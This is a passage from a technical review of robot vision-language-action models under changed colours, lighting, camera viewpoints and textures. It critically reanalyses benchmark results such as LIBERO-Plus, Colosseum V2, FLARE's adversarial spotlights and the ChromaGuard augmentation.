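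Liu and colleagues suggest that the agents inherited the preference from their vision models. For π0, fine-tuning is another possible source, since the demonstrations apparently used only the baseline red. *Learning to Grasp Anything by Playing with Random Toys* (2025) compared a grasping policy trained only on red toys with one trained on four colours. In six comparisons on real objects, the red-only policy did between 1.3 and 6.5 points worse. That loss is modest, so training on red could explain a small advantage for red but probably not a large one.

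MOKA and SimpleAgent had no training on the task, so their preference must have another cause, possibly contrast. A grey block may resemble the table or its own shadow, while a red one stands out from both. A tester could separate the effects of contrast and saturation by putting the same objects on a dark table and a light one. If white objects did well on the dark table, saturation would not be the main cause.

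π0's steady performance across colours is also weaker evidence of good vision than it seems. The scene has one object to grasp and only a few starting positions, all of which appeared in its training. It may need to know only roughly where the object is, much as π0.5 could pick up objects that masks partly covered.

When a task involves several coloured objects, the robot must also choose the right one. In *ManipScope*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) put a red, a blue and a green block in front of a robot and asked for the red one, then reset the scene and asked for the blue one. A robot that always grasps the same block gets at most one of the two requests right. π0.5 touched the correct block first on both requests in 29 of 40 pairs. Motus, a model that predicts video along with its movements, did so in 1 of 40, although it was right in 40% of the individual trials. It touched the red block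 first in 48 of its 80 trials.

The apparent preference for a vivid colour may come from the order in which the training demonstrations handled the blocks. On three training tasks, most of the models that Li and colleagues tested tended to move the same block first whatever the instruction, and it was the block that the demonstrations handled first. The researchers did not retrain any model with a different order, so they have not shown that the order causes the preference. The match is still a good reason to check the demonstrations before attributing a robot's colour preference to its vision model.

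### Does viewpoint matter most?

π0's success rate was 54% across the colours but 30% across the camera poses, and at some poses it failed completely. Its demonstrations had varied neither colour nor camera pose. *Do You Know Where Your Camera Is?* (2025) describes a likely mechanism. Policies that aren't given the camera's position often infer it from the fixed background, which fails when the camera moves.

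In the main results, the claim that viewpoint matters most does not hold for MOKA, the agent in which colour had the clearest effect. With Qwen-VL-Max, MOKA's coefficient was 139% for colour, 92% for camera pose and 49% for camera angle, and with GPT-4o the gap between colour and pose was even wider. With both VLMs, MOKA's success rate was also lowest when colour varied.

As with darkening and warping, the overall ranking depends on how large each change is. For example, moving the camera to the far side of a ring is a much larger change than rotating it by 6 degrees.

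Liu and colleagues also varied colour and camera pose together in one fixed context, with ten runs per combination and Qwen-VL-Max as the VLM. They calculated the bias coefficient for colour at each pose, then measured how much it varied between poses, again by dividing the standard deviation by the mean. They call the result the interaction effect coefficient. They also measured how much the bias coefficient for pose varied between colours.

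| Agent | Bias from colour | Its variation across poses | Bias from pose | Its variation across colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOKA | 100 | 42 | 139 | 51 |
| SimpleAgent | 132 | 70 | 133 | 18 |
| π0 | 110 | 58 | 104 | 19 |

On average, the bias from colour varied by 57% across poses, while the bias from pose varied by 30% across colours. The researchers conclude that viewpoint strongly amplifies the effect of colour, while the reverse effect is weaker. This pattern holds for two of the three agents, but MOKA shows the opposite.

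The figures for SimpleAgent and π0 don't establish amplification either. The interaction coefficient measures how much the colour coefficient varies, not whether moving the camera raises it. The colour coefficient also changes with the success rate, even if colour has no effect. With ten runs, chance alone gives a coefficient of 26% at a camera pose where the robot succeeds 60% of the time, and 95% where it succeeds 10% of the time. Success changes sharply from pose to pose, so the colour coefficient would too. π0's colour bias was 38% in the main test and 110% here, and its lower success at many poses probably accounts for part of the rise.

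A better test would compare the success rates for vivid and grey objects at each camera pose. If the gap were 10 points from the usual camera position and 30 points from the side, viewpoint would amplify the effect of colour.

### Where the colour words come from

Obscure colour names in the instructions are an unlikely cause of failure for SimpleAgent or π0. Some names on the web's colour list are obscure, and a robot asked for "the papaya whip cube" might fail because it did not know the phrase, even if it could see the cube. *RoboView-Bias* does not list its three wordings, but it gives one example that fits the scene, "Put the small geometry into the box", which names no colour. The three wordings also have the same meaning, so they are unlikely to name a colour that changes from trial to trial.

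MOKA generates colour words itself. Its planner described the same block at different times as a "geometric object", a "block" or a "red block", and the detector searched for whatever the planner wrote. The most common colours in these descriptions were grey, red, blue and green. Grey may be so common because the planner mistook shadows for the object's colour.

Adding a colour word to an instruction can help a robot or mislead it. In *Scale Up Strategically*, Qi, Ye and colleagues (2026) gave robot models impossible requests, such as for a blue cup when the scene held only a blue star and a red cup. Among attempts that followed either the colour or the noun, π0 chose the object of the right colour about 71% of the time and π0.5 about 79%. Both models are VLAs, and MOKA's detector may behave differently, but a wrong colour word could plausibly outweigh a correct noun in MOKA too.

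To test whether MOKA's planner and detector name colours differently, Liu and colleagues replaced the planner's colour word with the names of similar colours. In 17.78% of cases, a new word raised the detector's confidence by more than 0.03. So the two sometimes use different words for the same colour, as the VLMs in the first section did. But higher confidence doesn't always mean that the detector found the right object, and trying several words makes it more likely that one will score higher by chance. The experiment also doesn't show how many of MOKA's failed grasps were caused by a poor choice of colour word.

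### Rewriting the instruction

The researchers' remedy, the semantic grounding layer, rewrites the instruction before the agent acts on it. A VLM first lists the objects in the scene with their type, colour, size and position, and notes whether each is solid or hollow. If several objects could match the instruction, a set of rules picks a property that tells them apart, trying colour first, and the layer adds it to the instruction. In one example, "stack the cube" becomes "put the small red cube on the larger cube".

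With this layer, MOKA's bias coefficient fell by 54.5% in a test that varied colour and wording. SimpleAgent and π0 improved less, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the simple scenes. π0 had also learned the task from three fixed wordings, so a rewritten instruction may have been less similar to its training data than the original.

The coefficient can fall without colour mattering less. If MOKA started from the 139% of the main test, a reduction of 54.5% would bring it to about 63%. The same reduction would occur if average success rose from 23% to 50% and the spread between colours stayed the same. That would be a large practical improvement, but the robot would still do much better with some colours than with others.

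The layer may also work by making the descriptions consistent. A simple control would be to have the planner use "the small block" every time, with no colour. If that helped MOKA as much as the full layer, the main problem would be inconsistent descriptions, and identifying the colour would add little.

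## LIBERO-Plus and Colosseum V2: changed lighting, textures and colours in simulated manipulation

RoboView-Bias repeated a single grasping task in many colours. LIBERO-Plus and Colosseum V2 vary the lighting and surfaces across dozens of simulated tasks, with enough attempts to measure drops of a few percentage points in success rate. The success rates of the best recent robot models fall only slightly in tests of this kind. These models may process images well in changed light, or they may have learned movements that hardly depend on visual input. Most of the published scores are consistent with both explanations.

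### VLATest: lamps up to 20 times brighter or dimmer

In *VLATest*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) ran an early lighting test on seven VLAs released between 2022 and 2024. The models had four tasks, such as picking up an object or moving it next to another one. The researchers took the 1,434 attempts that succeeded in ordinary light and reran each three times, with the lamp anywhere between 20 times dimmer and 20 times brighter. On average, 61.3% still succeeded.

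Extra light reduced success more than dim light did. About 40% of attempts succeeded at more than eight times the normal light, compared with about 60% at 15% of the normal light. Clipping may explain the difference. If the simulator converts light to pixel values as DarkQA does, 20 times the light turns every pixel that had a value above about 65 pure white, which erases the differences between those pixels. A twentieth of the light lowers white to 65 but preserves most of the differences between pixels.

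The 61.3% average obscures two very different patterns. For five of the seven models, the table shows how many of its original successes each model repeated, averaged over the three reruns.

| Model | Picking up an object | Other three tasks |
|---|---|---|
| RT-1-58k | 142 of 282 (50%) | 109 of 109 (100%) |
| RT-1-400k | 163 of 344 (47%) | 98 of 100 (98%) |
| RT-1-X | 77 of 195 (40%) | 81 of 84 (96%) |
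| OpenVLA-7B | 21 of 59 (36%) | 158 of 158 (100%) |
| Octo-small | 0 of 8 (0%) | 9 of 46 (20%) |

Under changed lighting, OpenVLA failed almost two thirds of the pick-up runs it had previously completed, but none of the 474 reruns of the other three tasks. The lighting setting probably barely changed the camera images in those three tasks, since a model so fragile in one task is unlikely to be immune in the rest. Octo's failures are consistent with this, because Octo generates its movements from random numbers and can fail a rerun even when nothing has changed. Rerunning the same scenes in ordinary light would show how often that happens.

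Wang and colleagues call OpenVLA the most robust of the seven models because it repeated 77.9% of its successes overall, and they attribute this to the wide range of images in its training. But OpenVLA did worse than three versions of RT-1 in the one task where lighting clearly mattered.

The best newer models have kept roughly 85% to 100% of their success rate when the lighting changed, although some of the tests used much gentler changes. Some other models from 2025 kept little more than a third.

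### How LIBERO-Plus changes a scene

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) altered the 40 standard LIBERO tasks in seven ways, three of which concern light, surfaces and image quality.

- Lighting: the colour of the light, its direction, the strength of highlights on shiny objects, and whether the arm and the objects cast shadows.
- Background texture: a new look for the whole room, such as brick in place of a painted wall, or for the tabletop or floor. The room textures come from a collection of 950.
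- Sensor noise: motion blur, poor focus, zoom blur, fog, or a view through patterned glass, each at five strengths.

The other four move the outside camera, start the arm in a different pose, reword the instruction, and rearrange the objects or add new ones. None of the seven repaints the object the robot handles. The name "sensor noise" is misleading because it covers blur and haze but not the grain that made DarkQA's images so difficult.

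The researchers generated 500 variants for each factor in each of the four LIBERO suites, or 14,000 in all. The table shows success rates on the full set.

| Model | Unaltered | Lighting | Background | Sensor noise | Camera viewpoint | Arm's starting pose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 4.4 | 25.3 | 19.3 | 1.1 | 4.1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 85.8 | 92.4 | 76.7 | 59.7 | 37.2 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera | 95.3 | 68.2 | 92.5 | 51.4 | 16.8 | 43.7 |
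| OpenVLA-OFT, one model for all suites | 97.6 | 91.6 | 83.6 | 76.3 | 57.9 | 30.6 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 79.6 | 78.5 | 79.4 | 15.8 | 6.6 |
| π0-FAST | 85.5 | 73.0 | 67.7 | 75.8 | 66.4 | 24.8 |
| NORA | 87.9 | 31.0 | 50.5 | 17.6 | 4.0 | 41.1 |
| WorldVLA | 79.1 | 29.4 | 14.5 | 12.2 | 0.3 | 30.2 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 59.1 | 80.0 | 25.3 | 4.3 | 50.3 |
| RIPT-VLA | 97.5 | 87.9 | 90.4 | 73.8 | 58.3 | 36.7 |

OpenVLA-OFT is a later version of OpenVLA that predicts several movements at once, and RIPT-VLA adds reinforcement learning to it. Both lost about ten points when the lighting changed, while the original OpenVLA failed almost every time. For most of the models, a new camera position or starting pose hurt performance far more than new lighting or a new background.

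Fei and colleagues then removed the variants that most models had solved, rebalanced the types of change within each factor, and published the remaining 10,030 variants as the benchmark. Lighting scores rose, although removing easy variants should lower them. NORA went from 31.0% to 45.7%, and π0 from 79.6% to 85.0%. The rebalancing is probably responsible. If so, a lighting score depends heavily on how many variants tint the light and how many only remove shadows.

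Averaging over the suites hides just as much variation. On the published benchmark, UniVLA succeeded in 96.6% of the lighting variants in the Spatial suite but 25.6% of those in the Object suite.

Some newer models do better overall. The results in *SimpleMemVLA* (2026) work out to a success rate of about 78% across the benchmark, against 69.6% for OpenVLA-OFT. On the variants that all four models used to grade difficulty had failed, SimpleMemVLA succeeded 56.3% of the time. The paper breaks down its results by suite and difficulty, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from variants with changed lighting.

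### The wrist camera and the black images

Some models lose very little performance when the light changes. Fei and colleagues attribute this mainly to the camera on the robot's wrist, which shows the object and the gripper up close. They argue that changed lighting mostly affects the wider view from the external camera.

Results from the two versions of OpenVLA-OFT that differ mainly in this camera support this explanation. Changed lighting lowered the score by 11.3 points with the wrist camera and 27.1 without it, while blur and fog lowered it by 20.4 and 43.9. New background textures lowered it by only 2.8 points even without the wrist camera. A camera close to the table may help the model with shadows and tints, but something else must explain why it tolerates new background textures.

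The researchers also replaced the camera images with black ones. Success fell almost to zero when both views were black, but three models still succeeded 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of the time when only the outside view was black, so the wrist camera is often enough by itself. Blacking out only the wrist view would show how well the models work with the outside view alone.

The models fail almost completely on black images, which shows that they depend on camera input but doesn't show how they use it. A model that locates the bowl in the image would fail this test, but so would one that uses the image only to recognise a training scene and then repeats the movement it learned there. Black images are also unlike anything in training, which could itself cause failures. The policy that Chen and colleagues ran without image input still completed nearly all of the Object suite.

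### Two changes at once

A real kitchen in the evening may have both different lighting and a different tablecloth. Fei and colleagues tested pairs of changes on OpenVLA-OFT, with 2,000 attempts for each pair. With only the lighting changed, the model's success rate was 82.1%. If the two changes in a pair acted independently, each would remove the same share of successes as it does alone. The expected rate for a pair, as calculated here, is therefore the model's score without any changes, 97.1%, multiplied by the share of successes that remains after each change.

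| Lighting combined with | Expected if independent (%) | Observed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Background texture | 72.5 | 67.1 |
| Object layout | 60.7 | 57.2 |
| Sensor noise | 60.5 | 54.0 |
| Camera viewpoint | 48.4 | 39.7 |
| Arm's starting pose | 33.1 | 29.7 |

Models did somewhat worse than expected under every pair of changes. In the researchers' statistical test, the extra loss was clear only for camera viewpoint and sensor noise, and chance could account for the rest. So combined changes are harder mainly because the separate losses accumulate, and combining them adds a smaller loss.

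Older models' performance dropped more. *The Colosseum* (2024), the predecessor of Colosseum V2, tested robot models that learned from demonstrations. It found that single changes reduced their success rates by 30% to 50%, and that several changes together reduced them by at least 75%.

### Colosseum V2: the object, the table and the wall

*Colosseum V2* (Morgan, Oh and colleagues, 2026) separately varies surfaces that LIBERO-Plus either leaves unchanged or groups together. It changes the colour and the texture of four things independently: the object the robot handles, the object that receives it (such as a dish rack), the table and the background. Other tests change the colour of the light, add objects or move the camera, making eleven visual changes in total.

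The benchmark has 28 tasks, 16 for one arm and 12 for two. The researchers trained two models, π0.5 and the much smaller ACT, on 100 unaltered demonstrations per task. ACT learned only from these demonstrations. They ran 200 attempts for every combination of task and change, so a success rate near 50% on a single task is uncertain by about seven percentage points either way.

| Model | Arms | Unaltered success, all tasks (%) | Average loss from visual changes (%) |
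|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | One | 29.2 | 28.6 |
| ACT | Two | 44.5 | 29.1 |
| π0.5 | One | 21.2 | 7.7 |
| π0.5 | Two | 12.6 | 9.9 |

The paper doesn't make clear whether these losses are relative or in percentage points. The figures also exclude tasks in which the model succeeded less than 10% of the time without any change. For the two-armed π0.5, the paper gives two figures for the effect of a paraphrased instruction, 24.0% and 63.6%, and describes only the second as relative. If the first is in points, the model's initial success rate on the included tasks was about 38%. A loss of 9.9 points would then be about a quarter of its successes, and the model would seem much less robust than if 9.9% were a relative loss.

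Morgan and colleagues suggest that π0.5 copes better because its vision encoder is about 36 times larger than ACT's and was trained on many images before it controlled a robot. ACT's success also hardly changed when the researchers reworded, replaced or removed the instruction, so it apparently infers its task from the image alone. A change of appearance could therefore make ACT attempt the wrong task as well as misplace the object.

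The researchers repeated part of the experiment with ACT on a real arm, using five tasks and seven conditions, including a recoloured object, table or background and a coloured light. They ran 20 trials for each combination of task and condition. When each result was expressed as a percentage of the success rate without changes, simulation and reality differed by 12.3 percentage points on average. With so few trials, chance alone would produce a sizeable gap. The match is good enough to identify a change that ruins the robot's performance, but too rough to tell whether recolouring the table or the background does more harm.

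### Does the object matter more than its surroundings?

*The Colosseum* found that added objects, the target's colour and the lighting harmed the older models' performance most. *Colosseum V2* plots the performance loss for each surface separately, but its text discusses only averages that also include the moved camera and added objects.

*RoboPRO* (Li, Eret and colleagues, 2026) provides later evidence on π0.5 and similar models. It simulated 80 tasks for a two-armed robot in an office, a study and two kitchens. Its visual changes were blur, a shaking image and light scaled by a factor between 0.4 and 1.8, with shadows and directional light switched on or off. Its object-level changes made the tabletop shinier or rougher, put new textures on the furniture, or replaced the target or the obstacles with ones the models had never seen. The table gives success rates on 12 tasks.

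| Model | Unaltered | Visual changes | Object and surface changes | Reworded instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | 41 | 44 | 41 | 33 |
| π0 | 50 | 53 | 49 | 44 |
| π0.5 | 65 | 69 | 65 | 58 |

Changing the lighting or surfaces did not clearly lower the scores. The small gains under visual changes may be chance, since each unaltered score comes from about 480 attempts and has a standard error of about two points. Even an unfamiliar target object lowered π0.5's score by less than one point.

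Li and colleagues conclude that the models follow the name of the object in the instruction more than its appearance. A simpler explanation is that the models had already trained on changes like an unfamiliar mug, since the 16,000 demonstrations varied the objects and their positions, and half took place among clutter. The light was also never very dim. A factor of 0.4 leaves more light than the mildest level of DarkQA, which leaves a quarter.

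So older models were more sensitive to the target's colour than to most changes around it. Changing the object or its surroundings in RoboPRO did not have much effect on recent VLAs with varied training, so RoboPRO's results give no sign that the object matters more. But RoboPRO replaced whole objects instead of repainting familiar ones, so the two benchmarks' tests were different. All of these changes were drawn at random, whereas researchers optimised FLARE's spotlights and Tex3D's object textures to make robots fail on LIBERO.

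### RobustVLA: training on the most harmful change

*RobustVLA* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found that altering images at random during training, with the aim of making a robot more robust, can make it perform worse, and that the choice of alterations matters.

Their method fine-tunes π0 to produce the same movement whether or not the image or instruction has been altered. At each training step, it selects the type of alteration ω with the highest value of

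r(ω) + α √(ln n / n_ω)

Here r(ω) measures how much alteration ω has recently increased the model's error, n is the number of steps so far, and n_ω is the number of times the method has selected ω. The first term favours alterations that increase the error, the second favours those the method has rarely tried, and α sets the balance between them. The method also adds small errors to the movements in the training data, in whichever direction the model handles worst.

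The table compares success on LIBERO for π0, π0 trained with randomly chosen alterations, and RobustVLA. "Colour jitter" changes the image's brightness, contrast, saturation and sharpness after the camera has taken it.

| Change | π0 | Random alterations | RobustVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.0 | 94.8 | 95.5 |
| Lighting | 94.3 | 89.0 | 95.6 |
| Colour jitter | 61.7 | 54.0 | 69.5 |
| Random pixel noise | 51.4 | 64.1 | 93.8 |
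| Average of all 17 changes | 62.6 | 61.8 | 76.6 |

RobustVLA gained over 40 points on pixel noise but little on lighting, where π0 had lost only 1.7 points. That loss is surprisingly small, since π0 lost 14.6 points to changed lighting in LIBERO-Plus. The lighting changes in this test were substantial. The researchers varied the lamp's strength at random, so that it fell below a quarter of its average about one time in five, and they changed its direction every three simulation steps. But only LIBERO-Plus tints the light, so coloured light may do more damage than dim or moving light. Separate LIBERO-Plus scores for each type of lighting change could confirm this.

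RobustVLA's advantage was much larger on a real arm. Guo and colleagues trained the models on 25 demonstrations for each of four tasks, such as putting bread on a plate, and every model succeeded every time in undisturbed conditions. The disturbances were a neon light combined with stray objects, altered camera images, faulty motor control, and garbled spoken instructions. Across these disturbances, RobustVLA's success rate was 65.6 percentage points higher than the best alternative's.

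The neon light was only part of one of these four kinds of disturbance, so the gain is weak evidence about lighting in particular. More demonstrations also helped the ordinary model, π0, which rose on the first task from 37.5% with 25 demonstrations to 65.0% with 100, while RobustVLA rose from 92.5% to 95.0%. The researchers attribute some of π0's failures to the neon light, although changed lighting had barely affected the same kind of model in simulation.

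### Robust vision or a memorised movement

A small drop in success under changed lighting could result from either good vision or a memorised movement. A robot that has practised lifting a bowl that always stands in nearly the same place could repeat the movement while almost ignoring its camera. It would still succeed in red light, in dim light or in front of a brick wall, because none of these changes moves the bowl.

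LIBERO makes the second possibility realistic. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) calls the usual way of testing on it misleading and asks for tests that go beyond memorisation. *LIBERO-Plus* unintentionally demonstrates the problem. To build a training set, Fei and colleagues replayed the recorded movements from the original tasks, without a model looking at the scene, under new lighting, textures and camera positions. They kept the attempts that succeeded, which numbered more than 20,000.

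Training on the replays raised OpenVLA-OFT's score from 55.6% to 92.8% for new camera viewpoints and from 92.7% to 94.9% for lighting. Some of this gain must come from better vision. But every example trained the model to treat the old movement as correct, however different the scene looked. Success rose only from 21.7% to 30.3% when the arm started from a new pose, a change the training set did not include.

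Changing the arm's starting pose helps show whether a model is repeating memorised movements, because the task then requires a different movement. These models usually output shifts of the hand. If the arm starts five centimetres further left and repeats its usual shifts, the gripper closes five centimetres to the left of the bowl. π0 fell from 94.2% to 6.6% in this test. This suggests that it repeats memorised shifts but doesn't prove it, since an unfamiliar arm position could also confuse a model that looks for the bowl.

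Other evidence comes from *When Vision Overrides Language* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which tested models with changed instructions. With no instruction, OpenVLA-OFT still completed 69.1% of the LIBERO tasks and π0.5 completed 51.7%. When told to do a different but feasible task in a familiar scene, OpenVLA-OFT did that task 0.4% of the time and the task it had been trained on in that scene 78.6% of the time. For π0.5, the figures were 13.2% and 60.9%.

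So the scene often triggers a habit, though the model must still recognise the scene, and the habit need not be a fixed movement. When Fang and colleagues removed the object used in the practised task, the three models they tested touched the requested object 64.4% of the time, up from 39.0%. A model that was only repeating a memorised movement would have reached for the empty spot. The models seem to reach for a familiar object when they can see it, which is a fault in following instructions more than in vision.

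Researchers disagree about the cause of such habits. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) attributes them to shortcuts from the instruction, which override the model's visual input. *A³-VLA* (2026) attributes them to training that rewards the right movement without checking which parts of the image the model attends to. Its remedy rewards attention to the target object and the arm, and raised π0's average success on another set of simulated tasks from 47% to 64%.

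To tell robust vision from a memorised movement, a tester has to move the target and then change the light. The target must move farther than the gripper's margin for error, or the memorised movement may still catch it. If a model succeeds 90% of the time with the target in a new place and 87% when the light changes too, its vision can handle that change in light. Suppose instead that it succeeds 95% of the time with the target in its usual place and 93% when the light changes, but only 10% in the new place under either light. The two-point drop is then almost no evidence of how well its vision handles the change.

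Fei and colleagues came close to this experiment when they combined changed lighting with changed layouts. Under changed lighting, OpenVLA-OFT lost about 15% of its successes in the original layouts and 20% in the changed layouts, where its success rate fell from 71.8% to 57.2%. The difference between these two losses may be due to chance. But in some of the changed layouts, the target stays in place and other objects appear around it, so the old movement can still work. When they tested moved targets separately, success dropped sharply for most models even in ordinary light. Repeating the lighting test only on scenes with moved targets would show how much the model's tolerance of changed light depends on the target being in a familiar position.

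## FLARE and ChromaGuard: coloured spotlights and the ability to tell colours apart

The better robot models in LIBERO-Plus lost only ten to fifteen points when the lighting changed at random. In *Lights, Camera, Malfunction*, Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka (2026) of Keio University searched for lighting that does far more damage, and found that a single coloured spotlight can make a robot fail every attempt. The usual remedy, training on randomly recoloured images, restored much of the lost performance but left one model unable to choose between a red ball and a blue one. Their alternative, ChromaGuard, avoided this problem in one of the two VLAs they tested on a real arm.

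### Searching for a harmful spotlight

FLARE, the search method, adds a lamp to a simulated scene and varies its colour, brightness, height and beam. The robot attempts the task under each setting, and FLARE scores how far the arm strays from its usual path, how far it stops from its usual end point, and whether the task fails. After trying some random settings, FLARE concentrates on settings similar to those that have disrupted the robot most so far.

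The main target was SmolVLA, a small open VLA designed for low-cost robots. On LIBERO's Spatial suite, it succeeded in 81.2% of attempts in ordinary light, 15.4% under random spotlights and 0% under the optimised spotlight. Random spotlights alone caused about 66 of the 81 percentage points lost, so the model is vulnerable to strong spotlights in general, and optimisation only removed the remaining successes.

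The scoring formula also mattered little. When Watanabe and colleagues removed any one of its three parts, the success rate stayed at zero, and the arm's average deviation fell only from 29.1 centimetres to between 27.3 and 27.8.

OpenVLA did almost as badly under optimised spotlights.

| LIBERO suite | Ordinary light (%) | Optimised spotlight (%) | Average deviation of the arm (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|
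| Spatial | 84.0 | 1.6 | 15.1 |
| Object | 64.8 | 11.2 | 18.3 |
| Long | 54.8 | 10.4 | 19.8 |

But OpenVLA had already failed nearly every attempt under the random lighting changes of LIBERO-Plus, so these numbers don't show that defeating it requires a designed attack.

The simulator rendered shadows and reflections during testing but not during training. The spotlights therefore added moving shadows and bright patches that were new to SmolVLA, as well as a new colour. The researchers did not measure these effects separately, so it isn't clear how much of the drop in performance came from colour. A test under an ordinary white lamp, with shadows and reflections switched on, would have been a useful control.

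Real robots also have trouble with coloured light that nobody has optimised. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking VLA*, lit a two-armed robot's workspace in blue, red, pink, green and warm white. π0.5's success rate fell from 60% to 28% on making breakfast and from 80% to 56% on completing an equation with numbered blocks. Each figure comes from only 20 or 25 trials, and the coloured results pool all five lights, so they don't show which colour reduced success the most.

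Designed lighting can mislead both models that navigate and models that only answer questions. *Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used software to add a small triangle of coloured light to photographs, which cut LLaVA-1.6's share of correct answers from 64% to 26%.

### Random hues and grey images

Hue is an angle on a colour circle, with red at 0°, green at 120° and blue at 240°. Data augmentation can rotate all the hues in a training image by a random angle. LeRobot, the software Watanabe and colleagues used for training, rotates hues by at most 18° in either direction by default, so red still looks reddish. They widened the ranges for hue, saturation and brightness as far as they could without making the images unreadable.

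Recolouring a training image does not change the movement paired with it. A model can therefore reduce its errors during training by relying on outlines, brightness differences and positions, which change less than the colours do. A coloured lamp then disrupts less of the information the model uses.

Training with random recolouring seemed to work on a real arm. The task involved a single red ball, and each model had 40 trials in each kind of light. Under the spotlight, SmolVLA's success rate rose from 0% with ordinary training to 67.5% with random recolouring, and π0.5's rose from 25.0% to 77.5%. Neither did worse in normal light.

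Random recolouring doesn't always help this much. *Physically-based Lighting Generation for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) reports that a simpler robot model trained with it mostly failed under artificial red, green and blue light, often without reaching the object.

The Keio researchers removed the colour from the test images to find out what training on recoloured images had made worse. The table gives success rates in simulation.

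| LIBERO suite | Ordinary training, colour images | Ordinary training, grey images | Random recolouring, colour images | Random recolouring, grey images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 81.2 | 0.0 | 79.4 | 80.1 |
| Object | 89.4 | 10.0 | 89.8 | 90.5 |
| Long | 58.4 | 0.0 | 50.2 | 47.8 |

When trained with random recolouring, SmolVLA did as well without colour as with it. The researchers conclude that it had learned to discard colour as noise. LIBERO's tasks rarely require a robot to choose between objects that differ only in colour, so its scores do not show the harm of ignoring colour.

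The greyscale test shows that the model doesn't need colour for these tasks, but not that it can't use colour. The 90.5% on the Object suite is especially weak evidence, since a robot can complete nearly all of that suite with no images. The wider saturation range may also have included nearly grey images, in which case the model had trained on images like those in the test. It could then handle grey images and still use colour when a task required it. To rule that out, the researchers needed a task that is impossible without colour.

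### A red ball or a blue one

In the next task, a low-cost SO-101 arm had a red ball and a blue ball in front of it and had to pick the requested one. The 240 training demonstrations covered every arrangement of the two balls in four positions, so the models could not infer the right ball from position alone. Each model had 80 trials in normal light and 80 under the spotlight.

Watanabe and colleagues report each success rate and the share of failures in which the robot took the wrong ball. These percentages convert exactly into counts.

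| Model and training | Light | Success | Wrong ball | Other failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA, ordinary | Normal | 63 | 2 | 15 |
| SmolVLA, ordinary | Spotlight | 17 | 14 | 49 |
| SmolVLA, random recolouring | Normal | 39 | 37 | 4 |
| SmolVLA, random recolouring | Spotlight | 30 | 40 | 10 |
| SmolVLA, ChromaGuard | Normal | 76 | 0 | 4 |
| SmolVLA, ChromaGuard | Spotlight | 71 | 2 | 7 |
| π0.5, ordinary | Normal | 38 | 35 | 7 |
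| π0.5, ordinary | Spotlight | 15 | 23 | 42 |
| π0.5, random recolouring | Normal | 32 | 38 | 10 |
| π0.5, random recolouring | Spotlight | 38 | 37 | 5 |
| π0.5, ChromaGuard | Normal | 41 | 39 | 0 |
| π0.5, ChromaGuard | Spotlight | 44 | 33 | 3 |

After training with random recolouring, SmolVLA succeeded in 48.8% of trials in normal light, and 90.2% of its failures involved the wrong ball. It chose the right ball 39 times and the wrong one 37 times. Random choice would have been right in about 38 of those 76 trials, give or take four, so SmolVLA chose between colours no better than chance, although it handled the balls well. With ordinary training, it had picked the wrong ball only twice.

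For example, a hue rotation of 120° turns the red ball green and the blue ball red, but the instruction is still to take the red ball and the recorded movement still goes to the ball that is now green. Over many examples like this, the word "red" stops predicting which ball the arm should take.

In principle, a model could work out the hue rotation and reverse it, because the table and the arm change hue along with the balls. SmolVLA evidently did not learn to do this. The researchers had frozen its vision encoder, so the encoder's output for a given image was the same as before. The loss must have occurred in the part of the model that turns that output into movements.

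*ReShoot* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2026) adds new colours to the training data by using a video generator to redraw recorded demonstrations, for example with a red bowl in place of a black one, and a VLM to rewrite the instructions to match. This trains a robot to handle bowls of different colours, but not to recognise a red bowl under a green lamp. Success with recoloured objects rose from 0% to 42.9% on one real robot and from 0% to 47.5% on another. On LIBERO-Plus, the method improved the overall score but not the score for changed lighting.

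### Leaving the hue alone

ChromaGuard varies brightness, saturation, contrast and sharpness over wide ranges but never rotates the hue. With this training, SmolVLA succeeded in 95.0% of the two-ball trials in normal light and 88.8% under the spotlight. On the single-ball task, it succeeded in 67.5% of trials under the spotlight, the same as with random recolouring.

In normal light, both kinds of augmentation cut the failures unrelated to colour from 15 with ordinary training to 4. ChromaGuard's extra successes over random recolouring came entirely from choosing the right ball more often.

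Training that never changes the hue helps against coloured light partly because a spotlight also makes some areas much brighter and changes the contrast. The researchers tested this explanation by restricting the augmentation further, with 40 trials for each version under each light.

| What the training varied | Normal light (%) | Spotlight (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full ChromaGuard | 95.0 | 88.8 |
| All but saturation | 92.5 | 87.5 |
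| All but contrast | 90.0 | 75.0 |
| All but sharpness | 97.5 | 62.5 |
| All but brightness | 67.5 | 60.0 |
| Smaller changes in brightness and saturation | 82.5 | 45.0 |

Varying brightness and sharpness had a large effect, but varying saturation made no clear difference. None of these versions picked a wrong ball in normal light, which supports the idea that a stable hue is enough to tell red from blue.

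The other reason is that coloured light changes the hue of a vivid object less than one might expect. An example is the simplified camera from the first section under a greenish lamp with red, green and blue intensities of 0.4, 1.0 and 0.4.

| Object | Reflectance (red, green, blue) | Pixel under greenish light | Change in hue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red ball | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.32, 0.10, 0.04 | 0° to 13° |
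| Blue ball | 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | 0.04, 0.10, 0.32 | 240° to 227° |
| Pink ball | 0.8, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.32, 0.50, 0.20 | 0° to 96° |
| Grey table | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.20, 0.50, 0.20 | None to 120° |

The red ball reflects little green light, so the green lamp makes it much darker but barely changes its hue. ChromaGuard trains the model on this kind of change. The table turns bright green, but the robot doesn't need to identify the table's colour.

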